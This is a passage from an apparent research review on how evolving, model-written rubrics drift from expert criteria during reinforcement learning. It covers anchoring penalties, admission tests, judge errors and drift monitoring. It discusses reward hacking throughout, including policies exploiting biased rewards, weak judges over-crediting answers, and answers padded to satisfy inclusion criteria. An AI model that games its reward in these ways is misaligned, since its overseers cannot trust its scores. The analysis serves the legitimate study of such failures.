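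Experts can label only a few fresh responses per round, but a model can label the rest. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) correct the model's labels with a few true ones, much as in two-stage sampling. They build this correction into a test that remains valid under continual checking. They re-estimate the correction every round, so the guarantee against false alarms holds even if the model's labels are poor. For a rubric, the experts' preferences would be the true labels, and another model would predict them for the remaining pairs.

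### What people have tried so far

No published study appears to have run a sequential test on a rubric that changes during training. *Who Drifted* tests a changing judge with fixed criteria. Asgari and colleagues study changing criteria, but they compare versions with one-time tests on the verdicts that changed. In one case, 12 of 36 correct reports newly failed and none newly passed, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times. That is convincing for a single planned comparison, but false alarms would again accumulate if the test were repeated after every update.

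The closest work on training is *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It adds biases to the reward and finds the step at which the policy begins to exploit them. It defines this as the first step at which two smoothed measures both reach set thresholds. The measures are the gap between the biased reward and a clean one, and how common the shortcut is among high-scoring responses. The paper repeats the calculation with 12 pairs of thresholds and takes the most frequent result. This method dates the change in completed runs and offers no guarantee about false alarms during training. But measuring how quickly a sequential test detects drift would require runs like these, in which the date of the change is known.

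## Training runs with and without a tie to the seed

Audits and sequential tests can find drift only after it has begun. A team can also try to prevent drift by tying the rubric generator to the experts' criteria during training. Comparing training runs with and without this tie should show how much it helps. Few groups have made that comparison, and the most direct one also changed something else between runs.

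### Rewarding the generator for staying close

An anchoring penalty lowers the rubric generator's reward as its criteria move away from the seed. The clearest example is in *EvoRubrics*, which describes a different system from EvoRubric. The paper uses the physicians' criteria in HealthBench as the seed. The policy and the generator share a Qwen3 model of 4 or 8 billion parameters, and each adds its own small set of trainable weights. For each question, the policy writes four answers, and the generator, without seeing them, writes four rubrics of 9 to 11 criteria each. A judge then scores every answer with every rubric.

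The policy's reward is its average score over the four generated rubrics. The physicians' criteria play no part in it, so the system replaces the experts' list instead of extending it. The seed reaches the policy only through the generator's reward:

$$r = 0.25\,r_{\text{disc}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{div}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{align}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{cons}}$$

- Discrimination, $r_{\text{disc}}$, is the standard deviation of the scores that the rubric gives the four answers.
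- Diversity, $r_{\text{div}}$, measures how much the criteria differ from each other, using embeddings.
- Alignment, $r_{\text{align}}$, is the anchoring term. A judge rates the similarity of the generated rubric to the physicians' rubric from 0 to 10, and the system divides the rating by 10.
- Constructiveness, $r_{\text{cons}}$, also uses the seed. The policy revises its answers with the help of the generated rubric, and the term is the average gain in their scores on the physicians' criteria.

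One point of similarity is worth 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025. The generator can earn the same amount by spreading the answers' scores further apart. For example, if a rubric scores two answers 0.3 and two 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.2. Changing those scores to 0.2 and 0.8 raises it to 0.3, which makes up for one lost point of similarity.

The anchor is also weaker than its weight suggests, because training compares only the four rubrics for the same question. If all four get a similarity of 4 out of 10, subtracting the mean removes the alignment term, just as it removes a saturated criterion from the policy's reward. Training therefore doesn't penalize a generator whose rubrics have all moved equally far from the seed.

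A generated criterion can be worded like an expert's but reward the opposite behavior. During training, the generator wrote a rubric for a user who wanted a short summary of urgent warning signs in severe throat swelling. The rubric subtracts 6 points from a response that gives clear instructions on when to seek emergency care, and 7 from one that lists specific signs such as stridor, a harsh noise when breathing. A physician might have written both criteria, but with positive weights. A judge comparing the wording of the generated criteria with the physician's could easily rate them as similar. Measuring discrimination would not catch the mistake either, because a criterion separates answers equally well whether its weight is positive or negative.

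Constructiveness is more likely to detect a criterion that penalizes emergency instructions. Under the revision prompt, the policy must correct any weakness identified by a criterion with negative points, so it would remove the emergency instructions, and its score on the physicians' criteria would probably fall. Skalnes and colleagues used much the same procedure to evaluate generated criteria after the fact.

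### Closeness to the starting model

The generator in *EvoRubrics* has a further penalty, which people can easily mistake for an anchor to the seed. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained generator and the original model:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \pi_\psi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\psi(R \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(R \mid q)}\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $R$ is a rubric that the trained generator writes, $\pi_\psi$ is the probability that the trained generator writes $R$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the original model writes it. The divergence is zero when both models write each rubric with the same probability.

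A KL penalty discourages sudden changes and garbled text, but it contains no information about what physicians want. If the original model tends to reward thoroughness, the penalty helps preserve that tendency. A generator that learned to reproduce the physicians' list word for word would have perfect similarity to the seed but might have a large KL divergence from the original model. The coefficient here is only 0.0001, so the penalty has little effect either way.

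EvoRubric sets this coefficient to zero, but its verifier still ties training to the starting model, because a new criterion has to pass the untrained model's validity check.

### Anchored and self-supervised runs

*EvoRubrics* also reports a self-supervised run, with the 4B model, that tests whether the system needs experts. This run drops the alignment term and measures constructiveness on the generated rubric, so a rubric earns reward when the policy can revise its answers to satisfy that same rubric.

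The table compares this run with four others. HealthBench uses physicians' criteria and RaR-Medicine uses model-written ones, and the figures for both are percentages of the maximum score. FollowBench is not specific to medicine, and its figure is the percentage of instructions for which the answer obeys every constraint.

| 4B model | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
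| After supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Trained on the physicians' fixed criteria | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Trained with the self-supervised generator | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Trained with the anchored generator | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |

The anchored run did better on all three benchmarks, by 2.6 points on HealthBench and by 18.8 and 19.4 points on the other two. These results don't fit well with the explanation that the self-supervised criteria drifted and the anchor prevented this. HealthBench is the only one of the three that uses physicians' criteria, so if the self-supervised generator had moved far from what physicians value, the gap should be largest there.

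The run on the physicians' fixed criteria makes that conclusion even harder to draw. A fixed list can't drift from the seed, yet this run scored about as badly as the self-supervised one on RaR-Medicine and FollowBench. Much of the loss had happened before reinforcement learning began, during fine-tuning on another model's answers. Training with the anchored generator reversed that loss, but training on the seed itself did not, so preventing drift can't fully explain the recovery.

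*EvoRubrics* reports only one run of each experiment, and some of its other results vary a lot. For example, its version of OnlineRubrics scored 8.0 on HealthBench with the 4B model and 37.7 with the 8B model. Training on the physicians' fixed criteria barely changed the 8B model's scores on RaR-Medicine and FollowBench, so the poor results at 4B may be specific to that model or run. The self-supervised version has no 8B run. A gap of 2.6 points could therefore easily be chance, and even the experiments that showed larger gaps need repeating.

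The paper reports one sign of drift in the self-supervised generator, a tilt towards safety. On RubricBench, a judge using this generator's criteria was right on 53.8% of safety questions, compared with 35.0% for the anchored generator and 28.8% for the original model. On instruction following, the self-supervised generator did worse than the anchored one, at 45.2% against 59.7%. The paper attributes the tilt to the emphasis on safety in medical training data.

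The same paper's results for the fine-tuned model suggest a different explanation. Before reinforcement learning, that model's criteria already scored 57.5% on safety and 45.2% on instruction following. The self-supervised generator therefore seems to have stayed near its starting point on both, while the anchored generator moved away from it. A score of 53.8% is also barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two responses, so it is weak evidence of an excessive focus on safety.

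The self-supervised run changes two terms, so it can't isolate the effect of the alignment term. The ablations, in which the team removed parts of the generator's reward, give better evidence of that effect. All five reduced versions scored between 29.1 and 34.5 on HealthBench, compared with 36.6 for the full system, so removing alignment alone lowered the score by at least 2.1 points. Removing constructiveness or diversity had a larger effect on the medical benchmarks. If that result holds up, testing how a rubric changes answers is more useful than testing whether it resembles the seed. But each version was also run only once, and every run that kept the alignment term gave it the same weight, so the ablations don't show how strong the tie to the seed should be.

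### Keeping the original criteria in the score

EvoRubric ties the policy to the seed more directly, by keeping the base criteria in its reward permanently. Guan and colleagues tested the system's other parts by removing them one at a time and retraining the 8B model three times for each version. They scored the retrained models on held-out HealthBench questions and on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese clinical benchmark.

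| Version of the 8B model | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| Trained on fixed, model-written criteria | 38.9 | 53.0 |
| Full EvoRubric | 45.1 | 53.8 |
| Without the verifier | 43.1 | 47.8 |
| Without the pool of earlier criteria | 42.3 | 52.4 |
| Without training the generator directly | 41.6 | 49.9 |
| Without the reward for agreement between sets | 40.8 | 50.2 |
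| Without the reward for separating responses | 38.9 | 51.1 |

Removing the verifier lowered the HealthBench score by 2.0 points, the smallest drop of any ablation, even though 39% of the criteria in the final pools were then invalid. On LLMEval-Med, the score fell by 5.9 points, which left the policy below the untrained model. A team that looked only at HealthBench would have seen the policy improve by nine points and might never have read the criteria.

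On LLMEval-Med, the full system beat the fixed criteria by only 0.8 points, which is within the variation between runs. Every version with a component removed scored below the fixed criteria, although the one without the pool was close. Adding criteria seems to help on questions like those in training, but on other questions it may do harm unless all the safeguards are in place.

None of the ablations removed the base criteria, so their contribution is unknown. Guan and colleagues tracked each policy's score on its base criteria alone during training, and the policies that also trained on added criteria scored higher than those that trained only on the base list. This is reassuring because it means the additions didn't draw the policies away from the original criteria. It doesn't show that the additions were good, since a policy could satisfy every original criterion and still learn bad behavior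 from the added ones.

The runs that started from experts' criteria come closest to directly testing what happens when a model extends an expert's list. In those runs, a fixed list gave 41.8 on HealthBench and an extended one gave 44.6. The table's fixed and extended results, 38.9 and 45.1, are from runs that started from model-written criteria.

Using experts' criteria raises the score by about three points when the list stays fixed, and extending them adds almost three more. This is good evidence that the additions helped overall, because physicians' criteria determine the HealthBench score and the questions were new. Criteria from an untrained generator of the same size improved on the fixed model-written list by only 0.6 points, so merely having more criteria doesn't explain the gain.

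After extension, however, the expert list no longer had an advantage. The extended model-written list scored 0.5 points higher than the extended expert list, which is less than the variation between runs. The generator may have rediscovered most of what the experts had written, which would be encouraging for anyone without experts. Or the additions may have had so much influence that the starting list hardly mattered, which would be a reason to worry about drift. Reading the criteria could help distinguish between these explanations, but the human audit of EvoRubric left out the runs with experts' criteria.

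### Admission tests and frozen rubrics

A team can let a model propose any change and accept only those that pass a test on held-out cases, instead of penalising distance from the seed. *SkillCoach* does this for rubrics that assess how AI agents use "skills", which are written procedures for tasks such as auditing software. A model writes the initial rubric for each task from the procedure. In each round, another model studies how the rubric scored ten of the agent's attempts and proposes a change. The system tests the change on about five other attempts, which the proposing model never sees.

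A patch has to meet four conditions:

- It must not cause any more serious errors, such as giving credit for a step without evidence that the agent took it.
- It must raise an overall quality score by more than 0.2.
- The gain must include something more substantial than greater confidence on the judge's part.
- It must leave the key steps, the weights and the external check of the final result untouched.

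The process stops after six rounds, after three rejections in a row, or when the model produces no usable patch. The 28 tasks took 94 rounds in total, with at least three rounds each, so at least 18 tasks must have stopped after exactly three. For many of those, the test may have rejected every patch and kept the initial rubric.

If a patch makes the rubric wrong about one attempt in ten, a test on five attempts has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing the error. The quality score combines qualities such as how much evidence the judge cites and how compact the rubric is, but it doesn't measure agreement with experts.

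Even so, the rubrics improved on measures that the test did not use. Decisions to accept or reject an agent's attempt matched human-prepared references in 82% of cases with the initial rubrics and 96% with the final ones. The effect on training is less certain. After fine-tuning on examples selected with the initial rubrics, a 4B model solved 8 of 50 test tasks and a 9B model solved 14. With the final rubrics, they solved 12 and 16.

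Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tie the rubric to labelled outcomes. Their system, RubricForge, judges whether an agent completed a task. In one set of experiments, the agent handles customer-service requests, and a program checks the final state of the database to see whether it succeeded. A model reads cases that the current rubric misjudged, together with the correct labels, and rewrites the rubric. The system then picks the version that does best on a validation set and freezes it.

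Freezing the rubric prevents further drift in its text but brings the saturation and blind spots of a fixed list. The frozen rubric's quality is also limited by the labels used to choose it. RubricForge's validation set had 26 attempts, of which 4 were successes. The starting rubric was right on 17 and the chosen one on 20, fewer than the 22 that a rubric failing every attempt would have gotten right.

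On new attempts, the starting rubric wrongly passed 9 of 52 failures, and the chosen rubric wrongly passed 6. Quinn and colleagues emphasise this reduction because a false pass can put a broken agent into use, while a false fail only leads to a retry. They also say that the gain in overall agreement is not statistically significant.

Both rubrics passed only 2 of the 10 successful attempts. The starting rubric passed 11 attempts, and the chosen rubric correctly failed three of these. Three attempts drawn at random from the 11 would all be false passes about half the time, so the chosen rubric may simply be a little stricter. The experiment also has no version that evolved without labels, so it can't show whether the labels prevented drift.

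Labels can also come from an answer key. RLCER, the system in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, keeps only criteria that correlate with reaching the correct answer. Like EvoRubric, it uses one model to write both the solutions and the criteria. But the answer key is a firmer tie than a model's opinion, because the policy can't change it.

RLCER ties its criteria to correctness, though, and experts often care about more than that. A criterion that solutions should be easy to follow might not correlate with correctness, and the system would then discard it even if every teacher wanted it. The system would also keep a useless criterion, such as "shows at least ten steps", if longer solutions happened to be correct more often.

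### Retiring criteria

Removing criteria can change a rubric as much as adding them. When EvoRubric deletes a saturated criterion, the ranking of current responses stays the same, but the rubric loses a safeguard. For example, the generator might add a criterion against sharing insulin pens, and the policy might learn never to suggest sharing them. The system would then delete the criterion, and if the suggestion returned later, the generator would have to detect it again.

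*When the Critic Falls Behind* describes a gentler rule, used in a system that improves an agent's prompts, tools and memory and uses criteria to diagnose what goes wrong. A new criterion must first pass an entry check, which removes criteria that rarely apply, find no faults in failed attempts, or find faults regardless of success. It then goes on probation and becomes active once it proves useful for diagnosis. If the fault it describes stops occurring, the criterion becomes dormant, and it can become active again if the fault returns. The system retires only criteria that remain uninformative for a long time.

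Only the ten most useful active criteria guide the next change to the agent. A criterion ranks higher if it separates successes from failures well, covers many current failures, and doesn't duplicate others. The ranking uses a cautious estimate that places criteria with few observations lower, since they may look useful by luck. The system accepts a change only if the agent's score on separate validation tasks rises by more than a set amount. The criteria play no part in that decision, so a bad one can lead to wasted effort but doesn't change how success is measured.

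The paper also compares this system's changing criteria with frozen ones. On new tasks in five domains, the full version averaged 53.7%. It averaged 49.0% with all the ranked criteria instead of the top ten, 45.8% with no criteria, and 44.4% with the initial criteria frozen. The paper therefore concludes that a static rubric can be worse than none.

That conclusion is too strong. The frozen criteria did better than no criteria in three of the five domains, and the lower average comes from large losses in the other two, knowledge work and writing code. The initial criteria were also a model's diagnosis of an early agent's faults, so they go out of date as the agent improves. An expert's statement of what a good answer contains should last longer. The full version has a much clearer advantage over the frozen one, scoring 9.3 points higher on average and doing better in every domain.

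The rule for retiring criteria depends only on whether a criterion is useful for diagnosis. This is reasonable for added criteria, but applying it to seed criteria could gradually empty the experts' list, starting with the requirements the policy meets most reliably. A dormant state would be a good compromise for a criterion such as the one against freezing insulin, as long as the system keeps checking responses against it.

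### When to ask the experts again

All these ties use what experts or answer keys provided at the start. GrowLoop, which Lin and colleagues built, also has rules for when to collect more human labels. It starts with 200 responses on which three experts agreed, and a model revises the rubric until the judge's scores match most of these labels. The rubric is tied to the experts' ratings, so its wording can change freely.

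Two safeguards discourage revisions that fit only one case. Before accepting an edit, the system sets aside the case that prompted it and checks whether the edit still resolves other disagreements of the same kind. The rubric also has a length limit, and every insertion requires a deletion, which keeps narrow rules from building up but also removes existing content.

When the judge has problems with new conversations, the response depends on the cause:

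| What the system observes | What it does | New human labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Judges apply an existing part of the rubric inconsistently | Rewords that part using the existing labels | No |
| A repeated fault that no part of the rubric covers | Adds a new part | Yes |
| A repeated fault that existing parts cover only partly | Adds a new part and narrows the ones it overlaps with | Yes |
| A test conversation no longer separates the models | Replaces the conversation | No |
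| The strongest model does too well | Makes the conversations harder | No |

This is a sensible way to divide the work. Unlike rewording a criterion to match existing labels, adding a topic requires a new decision about values, and under the rules only people can make that decision.

The weak point is that a model decides which row applies. If it wrongly judges that the existing rubric already covers a fault, the system rewords the rubric without asking the experts. In the insulin example, a model might treat advice on rolling cloudy insulin as part of "correct storage" when a physician would call it a separate topic. The rule for rewording also depends on disagreement between judges, so a mistake that all judges share won't trigger it. A team could reduce both risks by sending experts a random sample of the changes the system classes as rewording.

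Lin and colleagues have tested one full cycle of these updates. They leave two parts for future work: a frozen set of cases for comparing rubric versions, and rules for returning to an earlier version. These would show whether many small automatic changes add up to drift.

### What a tie costs

A similarity penalty discourages useful additions along with useless ones. Suppose three generated rubrics for the insulin question all cover everything in the physician's list. The first adds nothing and gets a similarity of 9 out of 10. The second adds separate storage times for each type of insulin, and the third adds a requirement for bullet points. If the second and third both get 8, they lose the same 0.025 of reward. Any measure of distance from the seed treats refinement and drift alike, and giving the penalty a larger weight suppresses more of both.

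Constructiveness doesn't solve this problem because, like the other term, it can only reward qualities already in the seed. It rewards a rubric for improving answers by the physicians' criteria, so it can catch additions that make answers worse by those criteria. But if the physician never thought of separate storage times, including them doesn't count as an improvement.

An admission test can accept criteria that nobody foresaw, but its results become less reliable as the same labels are reused. For example, a team might test ten useless patches that each change 10 verdicts out of 100, with every change equally likely to be right or wrong. On average, the best of the ten will appear to improve agreement by nearly five points, and a team that accepts it will record progress that didn't happen. *When the Critic Falls Behind* guards against this by finding faults on one set of tasks, choosing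 changes on another, and reporting results on a third.

Using a measure in training also makes it less useful for detecting drift. Every criterion in EvoRubric's pools had passed its verifier, so the verifier's verdicts could not be used to detect the rise in invalid criteria that the annotators found. When a generator is rewarded for similarity to the seed, a high similarity score shows that the training worked, but the generator may have achieved it by copying the experts' phrasing.

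A team that wants both to tie the rubrics to the seed and to detect drift must therefore split its expert criteria before training. It could use two-thirds of each physician's criteria for the alignment term and withhold the rest. If the generated rubrics stay close to the training criteria but cover fewer and fewer of the withheld ones, the generator has learned to imitate the list without learning what the physician cares about. This is hard to test with short lists, because withholding a third of six criteria leaves only two to check against. The team can instead withhold whole questions, with all their criteria, and test the generator on those.

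## What changes in the criteria and the trained models reveal

A team can look for drift in the criteria that the rubric generator learns to write during training and in the responses that the policy learns to give. The criteria are easier to study because the team can have the generator write lists for the same questions at several points in training and compare them.

### How the text of the criteria changes

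*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for a system in which one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes both the responses and the criteria, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model is the judge. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the same models in a system called RACE. EvoLM alternates on a fixed schedule between training the model to write responses and training it to write criteria, while RACE switches to training criteria-writing when too many groups of responses get nearly identical high scores. Neither system starts from experts' criteria.

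Each team analysed the criteria for 100 prompts. They called a criterion "label-only" if it had at most 40 characters, as in "Keyword Frequency".

| | EvoLM | RACE |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only criteria | 21.9% → 0.3% | 20.9% → 9.9% |
| Criteria that state an expected value | 6.9% → 19.3% | 10.1% → 18.0% |
| Average length in characters | 59 → 112 | 57 → 63 |

The EvoLM percentages compare the untrained model with the model at training step 1,000, and the length of 59 is from step 100. The RACE figures compare steps 50 and 700.

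The generator's reward helps explain the direction of these changes. In EvoLM it is

$$R = 0.7\,\big[J(a^+) - J(a^-)\big] + 0.3\,F$$

$J$ is the judge's score for a response under the new rubric, $a^+$ is the response that counts as better, and $a^-$ is the other one. $F$ is 1 if the rubric is in the required format and 0 otherwise. The system makes the pairs from the policy's own output, for example by treating a recent response as better than one from earlier in training. A small judge separates these pairs more reliably when a criterion states exactly what to look for, so checkable criteria earn more reward.

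The same formula favours uneven weights. If the weights sum to one and a response's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, the gap between two responses is a weighted average of their gaps on each criterion. This gap is largest when all the weight is on the criterion that separates them best, whether or not experts consider that criterion important. The average weight of the heaviest criterion rose from 0.34 before training to 0.64 after. The generator's prompt also matters. With a different prompt, EvoLM ended up with 11.4 criteria per question, an average top weight of 0.12, and expected values in 7.3% of criteria.

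RACE also ranks each pair of responses by an earlier rubric's scores and penalises a new rubric that reverses the ranking. If the earlier rubric scored the wrong response higher, the generator loses reward for correcting the mistake.

### When "the answer is 144" is a refinement

Both papers use a question about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The answer is 144, the area of a square with sides of 12. The untrained model in EvoLM gives equal weight to five criteria: applying the perimeter formula, expressing the area in one variable, using a valid method to find the maximum area, calculating it correctly, and explaining that the area is largest when the rectangle is a square. The trained generator puts 0.80 of the weight on the answer being 144, 0.15 on using the formulas correctly, and 0.05 on a logical explanation.

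The criteria "The answer is 144" and "calculates the maximum area correctly" should lead to the same verdict on every response, because the question has only one right answer. A weak judge can apply the specific wording without solving the problem, so replacing the general wording with it is, on its own, a refinement.

The new weights are more debatable. Suppose one response says only "144". Another derives the result correctly and explains why a square is best, but then multiplies 12 by 12 and gets 142. The untrained model's criteria give the first response 0.20 and the second 0.80, and the trained generator's criteria reverse those scores. Someone who just needs the area would prefer the trained generator's ranking, while a maths teacher would probably prefer the untrained model's.

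An expected value can safely replace "is accurate" only if every accurate response contains it and every response that contains it is accurate. The criterion "says that opened insulin keeps for 28 days" meets neither condition. An accurate answer about degludec gives 56 days, and an answer that gives 28 days might also recommend freezing the insulin. The value must also be right, but neither system gives its generator an answer key. A generator that gets the answer wrong will therefore write a criterion that rewards the same mistake.

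Training doesn't have to narrow a rubric this much. RACE's final list for the rectangle question also requires the answer 144, but it keeps a separate criterion for explaining why the best rectangle is a square.

Narrowing is harder to judge outside mathematics. In another EvoLM example, a user describes a constant sense of dread and asks for help understanding it. At step 100, the generator put 0.40 of the weight on explaining dread accurately and 0.30 on clear, empathetic language. By step 1,000, it put 0.60 on coping strategies, 0.30 on possible causes and 0.10 on tone. One psychologist might call this drift because the user asked to understand the feeling, while another might think that a person in distress needs practical help more.

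### Why text statistics can't decide

The lists for the dread question became longer and more specific, just as the rectangle criteria did, so measuring length and specificity can't show which changes experts would endorse. Chen and colleagues similarly note that their own figures describe the form of the criteria and don't directly measure how well the criteria separate responses.

The counts can also be misleading about form. At step 100, EvoLM's main criterion for the rectangle question was "Provides the correct maximum area (144)", which counts as label-only because it has 39 characters, even though it states exactly what to check.

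The statistics also vary a lot between runs. When Chen and colleagues trained their own version of EvoLM, 11.8% of its final criteria were label-only, compared with the 0.3% that Li and colleagues reported. The difference is about as large as the whole improvement in RACE. In the rerun, the label-only share fell to 4% by step 400 and then rose again, so the result also depends on when a team measures it.

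Li and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing rankings. They used criteria from the trained generator to rank pairs of responses to HealthBench questions, and the rankings matched those from physicians' criteria 58.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the untrained model's criteria. On research questions with expert-written criteria, agreement rose from 57.2% to 59.3% after training. This suggests that the changes were refinements on balance, although guessing would score 50%. Because the small judge did the scoring, the gain may come partly from criteria that are easier to apply rather than from a better choice of what to reward.

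### Separating judge errors from faults in the rubric

The trained policy's responses can show whether a higher rubric score means better answers. If it doesn't, the cause could be either the judge or the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these causes by training a 7-billion-parameter policy on fixed, model-written criteria for medical and science questions. In each domain, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then assessed the responses.

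To measure judge errors, the panel applied the same criteria to the same responses as the training judge. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the policy had newly met according to the training judge and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. To find faults in the rubric, they had the panel compare responses from the trained and untrained policies, once with the rubric and once without it.

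| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected | Change in overall rating without the rubric (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Weak | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| Medical | Strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

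A stronger judge therefore removes much of the problem but not all of it. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several requirements and the response met only some of them. EvoLM's long criteria may be prone to the same error because they often combine several requirements. They specify more precisely what the judge should look for, but also contain more requirements that the judge could overlook.

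The clearest evidence of faults in the rubric is the reversal in the medical run with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't. The ratings without the rubric rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The responses had nearly tripled in length.

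The same models judged the same responses both times, which suggests that the criteria caused the reversal. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Comparing two judges that both use the rubric can't reveal this kind of fault, because their scores rise together if both correctly apply a bad criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) monitors training with such a comparison, checking the training judge against a stronger one every 20 steps.

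The ratings without the rubric also have weaknesses. Models, not people, gave them, and the prompt included an instruction to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The factual correctness scale also counts errors instead of measuring the share of claims that are wrong, so a longer answer can score lower even if it is equally reliable. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

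They repeated the comparison with the physicians' criteria in HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight is on things to avoid. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Among prompts where the panel had a clear winner both with and without the rubric, it preferred the trained policy when it saw the rubric and the untrained policy when it didn't in 33% of cases, compared with 70% for the model-written criteria. The physicians' criteria may be better, but the policy also had less opportunity to exploit their gaps because it had never trained on them.

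None of these runs added criteria during training, so a team that sees the same pattern with an extended rubric can't assume that the additions caused it. To find out, the team also needs a run on the seed criteria alone. If the rating given without the rubric falls by 1.0 points in the extended-rubric run and by 0.9 in the seed run, most of the drop happens without the added criteria. If it falls by 1.0 in the extended-rubric run and doesn't fall in the seed run, the added criteria are the likely cause.

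### What people preferred in EvoRubric's responses

People can also compare the responses directly. Guan and colleagues had three annotators compare final responses to 50 medical prompts without knowing which system had produced them. The responses came from the 8B EvoRubric policy and two policies whose added criteria came from a separate generator, which was an untrained 8B model for one policy and GPT-4.1 for the other. A verdict needed agreement from two annotators, and a three-way split counted as a tie.

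| EvoRubric's wins / ties / losses (%) | Against the untrained generator | Against GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 20 / 52 / 28 | 36 / 18 / 46 |
| Factual correctness | 40 / 22 / 38 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Conciseness | 54 / 36 / 10 | 68 / 18 / 14 |
| Relevance | 58 / 30 / 12 | 62 / 26 / 12 |
| Safety | 16 / 76 / 8 | 16 / 68 / 16 |
| Overall | 42 / 30 / 28 | 48 / 14 / 38 |

With only 50 prompts, the gains in conciseness and relevance are the only clear differences. Against the untrained generator, EvoRubric won 27 prompts and lost 5 on conciseness, which would be very unlikely by chance. It won 10 and lost 14 on completeness, and won 21 and lost 14 overall. Either of those results could easily be due to chance.

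If the loss of completeness is real, it looks more like a trade-off than drift. The annotators leaned towards EvoRubric overall even though they found its answers less complete. They rated most pairs equally safe, so the omissions probably weren't dangerous. In contrast, Mahmoud and colleagues found that completeness was the only quality that improved. One possible reason is EvoRubric's verifier, which rejects criteria that reward mere length. The penalty for very long output probably isn't the reason, because the baselines share the policy's training settings.

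Whether experts would accept the trade-off depends on what the answers leave out and who the experts are. Omitting either the storage time for degludec or the warning against freezing makes an answer about insulin less complete, but only the warning matters to everyone who uses insulin. The surgeons in the CLR-voyance audit wanted exhaustive answers and the family doctors didn't, so the two groups could reasonably disagree about the same change. Before training, a team could ask its experts which omissions they would tolerate, so that the results don't influence their answer.

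The comparison also can't show how adding criteria affected the policy, because both baselines added criteria too. Measuring that effect would require a policy trained only on expert-written seed criteria for comparison, with the experts who wrote them among the annotators.

### Why this evidence comes late and can't identify the criterion

A bad criterion has to influence many training steps before it visibly changes the responses, and other improvements can hide its effect. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected 39% of new credits at the first checkpoint, but the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. A team relying on that score would have seen no sign of a problem until after step 200.

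Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the team measures how much less probable the policy finds those answers when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without having it in the prompt. Across the four runs, changes in the gap had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's rubric score. The gap helps a team decide when to stop training with a weak judge, but it doesn't show whether the rubric has drifted, because it would also shrink as the policy learned a drifted rubric.

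Identifying the responsible criterion is even harder. The medical rubrics average about 26 criteria per question, so training on 12,519 questions involves more than 300,000 criteria. They all affect the same model, so a criterion for one question can change answers to others. For example, if hundreds of rubrics reward referring the user to a doctor, the model may start adding referrals to its answers to questions whose rubrics don't include them.

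Grouping the criteria by type narrows the search. For a given question, the policy's answers tended to be longer at checkpoints where they met more of the criteria that reward including something (a correlation of 0.53). Those answers also tended to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. Meeting more of the criteria about things to avoid was not associated with length. These correlations don't establish cause, which would have to be tested by retraining without one type of criterion. Each of the main runs took about a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, so retraining is practical for a few types but not for individual criteria.

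The team can use fewer resources by starting with pairs of responses on which the rubric and the blind raters disagree. They can remove one criterion at a time and see which removals bring the rubric's result into line with the raters' choice. This produces a short list of criteria that may be at fault, which experts can then read. It won't find faults caused by missing criteria, so the experts also need to read the responses and explain what the rubric failed to penalise.
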